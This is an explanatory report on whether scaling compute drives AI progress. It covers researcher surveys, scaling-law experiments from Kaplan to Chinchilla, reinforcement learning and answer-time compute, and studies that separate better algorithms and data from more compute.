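These surveys also go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, compares two surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060; in 2023, the date was 2047. The review also found that rephrasing such questions can change the answers substantially. The NLP survey came before ChatGPT, and the "current AI approaches" in the AAAI survey were those of 2024 and early 2025, so neither is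 a reliable guide to opinion now.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer poll wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. People who thought the technology was stuck would have less reason to want that. But someone could want it whether they expected the danger to come from larger models or from new ideas.

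### Why the caricatures lasted

Social media probably contributed to these misperceptions. The NLP survey asked about rules that restrict authors from circulating papers while anonymous reviewers are judging them, which researchers had argued about intensely on Twitter. 63 percent of respondents supported the rules, but on average they guessed that only about 51 percent would. Michael and colleagues suspected that the rules' critics had been more prominent online than in the field. Something similar may have happened with scaling. About three-quarters of respondents followed or posted about research on Twitter, and de Freitas's two opening lines were far easier to repeat than his list. This evidence is only suggestive, because people can misjudge their colleagues' views for other reasons.

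The evidence about unequal access to compute is better. AAAI's report says that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop, and that more and more researchers work for companies, where the hardware is easier to get. If scale matters most, a professor with a few graphics chips has little chance of contributing to the main line of progress. In the NLP survey, 74 percent thought that private firms had too much influence over the field. The figure was 82 percent among academics and 58 percent among people in industry.

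Respondents who worried about private firms also tended to think that the field focused too much on scale. The correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was the strongest that the team found between different parts of the survey. The dispute over whether scaling works had become partly about who gets to do research. But the correlation doesn't show that people doubt scaling because they can't afford it. Concern about carbon emissions correlated almost as strongly with the complaint about scale, and more than half of the respondents in industry also worried about private firms.

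Many of the loudest participants also had money or reputations at stake. Altman was running OpenAI when he mocked sceptics. Elon Musk, who shared a meme in June 2024 ridiculing the idea of a wall, was building the Grok models and soon promised that the next one would be the smartest AI on earth. On the other side, Nautilus describes Marcus as the founder of two AI companies and a co-author of *Rebooting AI*, which argues for a fundamental rethink. His essay there also names IBM, where Rossi works, among the companies investing seriously in neurosymbolic research.

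The size of the investment made the caricature of the advocates more believable. In Fortune, Marcus put the investment at around half a trillion dollars and wrote that it rested on the premise that pure scaling would produce AGI. But the spending doesn't show what the buyers believe, because a company that expects to need new ideas still has to buy chips to test them and to serve its customers.

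## Scaling-law experiments: what they predict and what they leave open

Between 2017 and 2022, teams at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind tested whether loss keeps falling as models grow by training hundreds of networks of different sizes and fitting formulas to the results. The formulas predict loss very well and are the best evidence the advocates of scaling have, but most of the dispute was about things other than loss.

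### How a scaling law is measured

Researchers train many networks that differ mainly in scale, perhaps from a million parameters to a billion, and record each one's loss on text it hasn't seen. On an ordinary graph, the losses drop steeply at first and then more and more slowly. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity by a fixed amount, they often lie close to a straight line. Such a line is a power law:

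*L* = *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* sets how steeply it falls. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, from any starting point on the line. Parameters or data can replace compute in the formula. Researchers extend the line to forecast a larger model's loss.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The team started with 0.1 percent of a training set and repeatedly doubled the amount, searching for the best network at each size and testing them all on the same held-out examples. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the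 exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes four times the data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 225 times the data with the 0.128 that the team measured in translation.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered the line relating error to data without making it steeper. In machine translation, a design that made 10 percent fewer errors would give the same improvement as about 2.3 times the data, at any dataset size. Advocates of scale can reply that more data would have achieved the same result, while sceptics can reply that the better design achieved it without extra data.

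Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured transformers at OpenAI, with Amodei among the authors. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate power law for each thing that might hold a model back:

| What is in short supply | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Range over which the law held |
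|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | a factor of about a million |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | a factor of more than 100 |
| Compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | a factor of about 100 million |

The shape of the network made surprisingly little difference. A wide 6-layer model came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48-layer design and a similar number of parameters. Loss falls so slowly with size, however, that closing a 3 percent gap through size alone would take nearly 50 percent more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues were also mostly varying the depth, width and number of attention heads of a single architecture, so the result doesn't prove that architecture doesn't matter, though people sometimes cite it that way. The older recurrent networks they tried did worse on tokens late in a passage.

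Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical explanation for any of their scaling laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3 tested the line at about a hundred times more compute. The curve for GPT-3 and its smaller versions, which Branwen uses in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is

*L* = 2.57 × *C*<sup>−0.048</sup>

with *C* in petaflop/s-days. One of these is the work of a machine that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. With 1,000 times the compute, the formula gives 1.24. To halve GPT-3's loss would take nearly 2 million times the compute.

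These losses are in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use the logarithm to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Branwen compared GPT-2's loss in bits (3.32) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73) when he claimed that GPT-3 had halved the loss. GPT-2's loss in nats was 2.30. Perplexity, which measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, did nearly halve, from about 10 to 5.7.

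The choice of units also affects how far GPT-3 appears to be from human performance. Branwen guessed that its error was about twice a person's and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times the compute, an extrapolation he called irresponsible. But GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and the tokens in OpenAI's web text averaged 4.3 characters, so the loss is roughly 0.6 bits per character, close to the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. The texts differ and the human figure is rough, so this doesn't show that GPT-3 had matched people, but it suggests that a model can come fairly close to them at predicting text while remaining far behind at most other things. That would weaken the argument that the last few tenths of a bit require understanding.

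The line can't continue indefinitely, because the loss must level off at the entropy of the text. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws would contradict each other before then. Their rule for allocating compute added data so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten in compute, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Months later, GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of their estimate.

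### Chinchilla and the cost of a wrong slope

That rule for allocating compute turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. This looks odd given their own exponents, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss with fewer tokens. Companies followed the advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia was trained on about half a token per parameter.

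In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. In one experiment, they fixed compute at nine different levels and varied the model's size at each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models couldn't learn enough and very large ones used up the compute before they had seen enough text. The way the best size grew with compute implied that parameters and training tokens should increase at the same rate, so ten times the compute would call for about 3.2 times as many of each.

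The difference came partly from how Kaplan's team measured the losses of short training runs. Training adjusts a model's parameters in large steps at first, then in smaller ones, on a set schedule. The team took losses from partway through long schedules, when the steps were still large, so short runs looked worse than they needed to. This made it seem that model size should take a growing share of larger computing budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later studies that found another cause. Kaplan's team had left out the parameters of the table that converts tokens into numbers. Those parameters hardly matter in a large model, but a model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters that the team counted and 6.4 million that it didn't.

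Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. It did better than Gopher on 51 subjects and worse on 4, and it needed less compute to run. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 percent a year later. Chinchilla also had a slightly improved training method, so not all of the gain came from the new balance of size and data. But the team had predicted the result before training the model, which makes it better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

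They summarised the experiments in a formula with two variables:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and it should equal the true randomness of the text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

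The published constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The original fit went wrong because the team averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped early. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding added to the error. The new fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

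With those constants, the formula accounts for the contest like this. The last column is a hypothetical model half Chinchilla's size.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Half-size model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| *E* | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Cost of finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Cost of finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
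| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 | 1.974 |

Much of Gopher's training compute went into model size, although limited training data added more to its loss. The best split is the one where a little more compute would reduce the loss equally whether it went to a larger model or to more data. With the fitted exponents, this happens when limited model size and limited data add about the same amount to the loss, as they do for Chinchilla.

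A model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 30 percent more training compute to reach the same loss, but it would use half as much compute for each answer. A company with many users would accept that tradeoff. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is therefore best only for minimizing training compute, and developers often train small models on far more text than it prescribes.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM. This advance in method came from studying scale, so it's hard to say which camp should get the credit.

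The returns to compute look larger when the fitted curve includes the constant *E*. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly every study gets a compute exponent of about 0.05 when it fits a plain power law. With Chinchilla's original constants, the exponent for the part of the loss above *E* is about 0.154. So from similar experiments, a sceptic can fairly say that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent, and an advocate can fairly say that it removes 30 percent of the loss above *E*.

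It also means nobody should take the figure of 1.24 for a larger GPT-3 literally, since both estimates of *E* are well above it. The models used different text and tokens, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a formula without a floor will predict too low a loss at a large enough scale.

### A prediction made in advance

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately from much smaller models. OpenAI trained these models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, without using any partial results from that run. The loss was measured on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

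OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss showed that scaling laws could do more than fit past results. It extrapolated across four powers of ten in compute, which is rare in any experimental field. But the forecast concerned loss, for one method, and OpenAI had designed its whole system to behave predictably. The GPT-4 Technical Report says that OpenAI could predict "some aspects" of the model's performance.

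Loss doesn't fall like this just because somebody makes a network larger. Several things have to work at once, and each has to go on working as the model grows:

- The training objective must keep rewarding further learning. Next-token prediction does, because the only way to lower the loss is to predict better. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories can get nearly perfect scores while ignoring most of what is in them.
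- The data must be rich but still learnable.
- Signals and corrections must pass through every layer without dying out or exploding, a problem that tends to get worse with size.
- The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, must stay stable. The simplest kind usually fails on large language models.
- The software must be free of mistakes that only a large model will find.

The last condition is less obvious than the others. A bug might leak a tiny amount of information about later tokens into the prediction of the current one. A small model can't use such a weak signal, so its results look normal and experiments at that size wouldn't reveal the bug. A larger model learns to exploit the leak, then fails when the later tokens aren't available. Conditions like these help explain why the field took so long to discover scaling, since anyone could try a bigger network but most who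 did hadn't met all the conditions.

### What a loss curve leaves out

These formulas predict loss and have no term for abilities. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, comparing loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing which technologies drive it. Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.026 lower than Gopher's, a difference of about 1 percent. Nobody could have worked out from that difference that Chinchilla would score 7.6 points higher on MMLU, or the same on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Whether some abilities appear suddenly is a separate dispute. Predicting even a gradual one requires a second curve relating loss to performance on the task, and that curve differs from task to task.

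Lower loss doesn't always mean better mathematics, partly because of the training data. A model trained on web pages learns about celebrities, forum arguments and advertising as well as mathematics, and all of it counts towards the loss. While a model is weak, getting better at predicting web text in general also improves its mathematics. Later, the two stop improving together because the remaining gains in prediction are mostly on other subjects. If developers choose text closer to the skill they want, a much smaller model can learn it. Mathematical writing isn't especially hard to predict, since textbooks follow conventions that blogs may not.

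The formulas predict that a limited supply of data limits how far the loss can fall. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.075 however large the model becomes, so the loss can't fall below 1.89. By Hoffmann's estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. The formulas assume fresh text, and they don't show whether that much good text exists.

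*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the worry about a data shortage as a debate between two invented characters. The Skeptic supposes that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10<sup>35</sup> operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would require about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> tokens, which the Skeptic thinks is 100,000 times more than the world has. Reusing text and adding pictures might increase the supply a few times over, but not 100,000 times. The Believer answers that models can generate their own training data. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, its developers can reward the successful attempt, and soon it will succeed ten times in a hundred. The Skeptic replies that nobody has shown that this adds to a model's underlying abilities.

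The Skeptic's concern about running out of text was reasonable in December 2023. Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, but he thought that models were in serious trouble if synthetic data failed. Since then the Believer's method has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the shortage of text did not stop progress, at least in those fields. The Skeptic's figure of 10<sup>35</sup> also assumed that methods would not change, but a scaling law describes only the method that produced it. Hestness and colleagues had already found that a better model design shifts the scaling-law line, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data changes the best number of tokens per parameter.

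### The disappointment of 2025

The largest pretraining runs of 2025 disappointed many people. The usual example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February and withdrew from its API within months, presumably because it cost so much to run. Headlines about the end of scaling followed. But no company published a loss curve that departed from the predicted trend, and there are at least three other possible explanations for the disappointment.

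The first is that the law held and the returns were small. Under the corrected formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute, allocated optimally, lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92. There is little reason to expect a dramatic improvement from a drop that small, although a drop half that size accompanied Chinchilla's large gain on MMLU.

Developers may also have passed up larger base models because post-training was a better use of their money. By one rough estimate, an extra dollar spent on post-training in 2025 brought about 30 times as much improvement as an extra dollar spent on pretraining. If so, it would have made little sense to pay for a larger base model, even if it would have been better.

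The third explanation is hardware. A very large model has to be spread over many chips and answers quickly and cheaply only if those chips share enough fast memory. In early 2025 most of Nvidia's servers closely linked 8 chips, and racks that linked 72 were only starting to arrive. GPT-4.5 was therefore slow and expensive to run, which also made it a poor candidate for reinforcement learning, in which a model must produce a huge number of answers. People were comparing a large model that had little of this training with smaller models that had a lot of it.

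I find the second and third explanations more convincing than the idea that pretraining had stopped working, mainly because they account for what companies did next. If they are right, larger base models should become worth training again as better-connected chips become common. If companies then train larger models and still gain little, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

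The newer kinds of scaling became public with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, one against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the compute spent while answering. In both charts, the scores rose in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis.

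The line for compute at answer time was steeper. A hundred times more of it raised the score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 covered a range of about that size and showed a rise from 26 to 88 percent. Ten times more reinforcement learning raised the score roughly as much as three times the compute at answer time.

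Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because it gives a model so little information to learn from. In pretraining, every token comes with a right answer, and each one still provided an average of 2.5 bits of information at the end of GPT-3's training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. If the model succeeds one time in a hundred, the signal averages 0.08 bits per attempt, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore needed a good pretrained model to start from.

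At first, developers spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could multiply it by ten and add only about a tenth to the total cost of training. That stage ended quickly. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole of training 5.5 times as expensive.

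The philosopher compares this with the old kind of scaling, in which each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining. Two published estimates suggest that such a step improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more compute at answer time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as answer-time compute does, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that increase would be far beyond any budget. Developers can still use more compute at answer time, but they pay for it with every question, whereas they pay for training only once.

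The millionfold figure is the product of several uncertain estimates and is very sensitive to them. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many powers of ten, the figure would be about 30,000. The charts behind it have no numbers on their horizontal axes and cover only a few tests from one company. Percentage scores are also a poor measure of ability, because they have to flatten out as they near 100, however the underlying ability changes.

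A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes methods won't improve. Someone could have made a similar argument about pretraining in 2023, just before the focus shifted to reinforcement learning. If better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year and better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, effective compute per dollar grows tenfold every 19 months. Cost also matters less for some questions. Few people would pay $100,000 for an answer to an ordinary question, but a laboratory might pay it for the solution to an important research problem.

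Researchers also disagree about how far reinforcement learning carries over to tasks that no program can check. It seems to teach some general habits, such as going back when a line of reasoning fails, or reading the documentation before writing code. Outsiders can't easily measure whether it teaches much more, because companies don't disclose which tasks they trained their models on.

Reinforcement learning still had no publicly accepted scaling law in August 2026. The pessimistic calculation dates from October 2025, and models kept improving rapidly after it. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles came eleven months later. More reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, larger base models and better methods may all have contributed to these gains, and the published curves can't be used to tell how much each one did.

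## Experiments that separate better algorithms from more compute

At least for pretraining, researchers have tried to measure how much progress came from better methods and how much from more compute. They usually express the value of a method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to get the same benefit without the method. If a laboratory needs 900 units of compute to reach a certain loss with its old method and 300 with a new one, the gain is 3. The laboratory can save two-thirds of its compute, or use all 900 units to get a model that would have needed 2,700 units with the old method. The second option relies on the important assumption that the gain is as large at 900 units as at 300.

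Researchers estimate these gains in two ways. In an ablation experiment, they take a modern training recipe, replace one part with its older equivalent, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well. In the statistical approach, they collect published results from many years and fit a model that separates the effect of the date from the effect of size. Ablations are better controlled, but retraining takes a lot of compute, so the models are usually tiny. The statistical approach can include very large models, but these differ in dozens of ways.

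### An estimate from 231 published models

The best-known statistical estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on the same few collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D* with "effective" quantities that grow with the year of publication *Y*:

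*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* × *e*<sup>*g*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>  and  *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* × *e*<sup>*h*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

*Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and the growth rates *g* and *h* are estimated from the fit. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, they would double effective compute every 8 months.

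Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period, while physical compute grew about a millionfold.

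To divide the credit, the team used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Suppose more compute alone would improve a score by 6 points, a better algorithm alone by 2, and both together by 10. If compute is added first, it is credited with 6 points and the algorithm with 4. If the algorithm is added first, it is credited with 2 and compute with 8. The averages are 7 for compute and 3 for the algorithm. By this method, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models and algorithms for the rest. The algorithms' share fell from about 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one to about 7 percent of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

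The estimate behind those shares, which advocates of scaling can quote, is shaky. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000 times. The formula also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, and it treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this last assumption could make the estimated growth rate far too high or too low, perhaps as much as nine times too high. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Published estimates of the growth rate for pretraining range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

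### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency by experiment. They built a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its parts for older ones, retuned the size of the training steps each time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

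| Newer part | What it changes | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | The simple function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | How the model keeps track of the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalising before attention | When the network rescales its numbers | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | How it rescales them | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | How quickly the training steps shrink | Less than 1.05 |
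| AdamW | How training chooses the size of each step | 1.87 (1.67 in a later revision) |

The gains are small, and they don't multiply. When the team put four old parts back together to make something like the 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, rather than the 3.43 times expected from the separate results. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the original because nothing else fits it, so anyone judging by that test would overestimate how much engines had improved.

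Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers introducing a new method usually report a much larger gain than later comparisons do. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google saw the same problem in 2021, when they rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that the benefits of most didn't carry over. An improvement can depend on details of its inventors' code, or the inventors may have tuned their own method more carefully than the one they compared it with.

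In the ablations, even the modern transformer was only 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Adding rough estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, brought the total gain to a factor of about 60. That left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

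### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing factor when they trained both designs at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 11 million for the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. By extending the curves, they estimated that it would need about 91 times as much at the scale of the leading models of 2017.

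The reason is that the transformer's loss falls along a steeper line. Write *b*<sub>old</sub> and *b*<sub>new</sub> for the exponents of two scaling laws, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. The older method with compute *C* matches the newer one with compute *C*/*f*, where

*f*(*C*) = *k* × *C*<sup>1 − *b*<sub>old</sub>/*b*<sub>new</sub></sup>

and *k* is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If they are, say, 0.06 and 0.09, the gain grows with the cube root of compute, so a thousand times more compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. The modern transformer and the 2017-style one had almost the same exponent, so the refinements made since 2017 seem to give a fixed gain. The exponent for the LSTM was clearly lower.

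For 2023, the extrapolation gives a total gain of about 6,930-fold over the LSTM. The move to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 725, Chinchilla's better balance of size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. For 2025, the total is 21,400. Measured "algorithmic progress" could triple in those two years without any new algorithms because the team assumed that the largest training runs had grown about 15-fold. Taken literally, the 2025 figure means that an LSTM trained with 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would be no better than a modern transformer trained with 10<sup>19</sup>, which is less than the larger 2017 transformer used.

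It would be unwise to take this estimate too literally, because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations and extended the trend line about a millionfold. In a later revision of the paper, the transformer's advantage is 7.9 times at the smallest scale, 29 times at the larger one and about 77 times at 2017 scale. The total for 2023 drops by half, to 3,360, even though the measured points hardly changed. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

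Other features of the experiment could have made the gap look too small. The models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on tokens late in a long passage. Counting operations also doesn't measure how long training takes. An LSTM can't process tokens in parallel, so a company that could pay for 20,000 times the operations might still wait a very long time for the model.

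Independent evidence supports the direction of the effect, if not its exact size. In speech recognition, a 2021 study of acoustic models found that transformers had a steeper scaling exponent than LSTMs. Another group estimated the transformer's gain in language at 20 to 50 times at around 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Ho and colleagues had estimated 7.2 times, but their interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula also assumed that the transformer lowered reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, so they couldn't have detected a steeper slope.

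### Why both camps can cite the result

An advocate of scaling can point out that switching from LSTMs to transformers multiplied the effect of compute by about 6 on a small budget and perhaps by thousands on a large one. So most of the progress that people had credited to 11 years of clever ideas came from one idea, which helped more as companies bought more chips. A sceptic can answer that the same chips would have achieved far less with LSTMs. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a company that relied on scale in 2016 and kept its architecture would have wasted nearly all the money it spent on chips.

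Both are right, because the effects of compute and algorithms multiply. In the 10-point example, 2 points appeared only when compute and the algorithm were combined, and Shapley values split those 2 equally by convention. For the transformer, this shared part is most of the total, so the percentage credited to compute depends largely on how the shared part is split.

Even the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. The models' efficiency improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't improve relative to an ordinary transformer, because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. A forecaster who extends the 63 percent trend may be assuming that new algorithms will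 be found.

The result also supports Patel's reply to Sutskever that the transformer earned its reputation only at much larger scales than those of its first experiments. A sixfold gain in a small experiment is useful but not revolutionary, and a future method might look worse than a transformer until someone trains a large version. So the companies that LeCun, Silver and Sutton have founded may need a great deal of compute just to find out whether their ideas work.

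### How often does an architecture change the slope?

Most comparisons support Hestness and colleagues' conclusion that steeper lines are rare. If they were common, sceptics could expect the next architecture to make today's models obsolete fairly soon. In translation, a 2022 study found little difference in slope between several transformer arrangements, including one that mixed in LSTM parts. Newer optimisers such as Muon also seem to leave the slope nearly unchanged.

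Yi Tay and colleagues at Google found more variety in 2022, when they trained ten architectures at a range of sizes. Some scaled noticeably worse than the ordinary transformer, and the best design at one size wasn't always the best at another, so small tests may not identify the best architecture for a large model. The results are also evidence against the idea that architecture stops mattering once a model is large enough, though increasing size mostly favoured the standard transformer over the alternatives.

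Mixture-of-experts may be a more recent exception. Forethought's 2026 analysis *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with compute. The estimated gain is 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> operations in one study and 20 times at only 10<sup>20</sup> in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above the constant factor of 2 that the MIT team used. If they are right, the transformer was not the last change to bring larger gains at larger scales. Mixture-of-experts can be classed as either a new architecture or a kind of transformer, so this won't settle the argument over paradigms either.

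### How much of the progress was better data?

None of these architecture experiments can fully show how much better training data helps, because they measure loss on a fixed collection of text, where a model that has learned from better text has no particular advantage. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that Dwarkesh Patel published in 2026, combined seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public collections of training text from the same years. It tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions instead of comparing their loss.

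At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved the model as much as using 12 times the compute would have. Replacing the GPT-2 recipe with a 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. The older text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer collection started from a much larger part of the web, and a trained classifier selected the pages most likely to improve a model.

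These gains overlap too. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, but measured jointly they gave about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. That is far below the trend of nearly 3 times a year that Ho's team had found, perhaps because the experiment was small and left out synthetic data and better tokenisers.

The choice of test also matters. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on the smaller and older Reddit-based collection. This is unsurprising, because the test consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections quite differently, so the factor of 12 partly measures how closely the newer text resembles the questions.

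Better data may also help large models less. A small network has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from filtered text, while a large one can absorb low-quality text and still learn from the rest. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm at high compute, where keeping all the data worked best. Better architecture seems to help large models more. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, work on models was probably valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs stable and fitting them into memory. An experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> operations would show almost none of this benefit.

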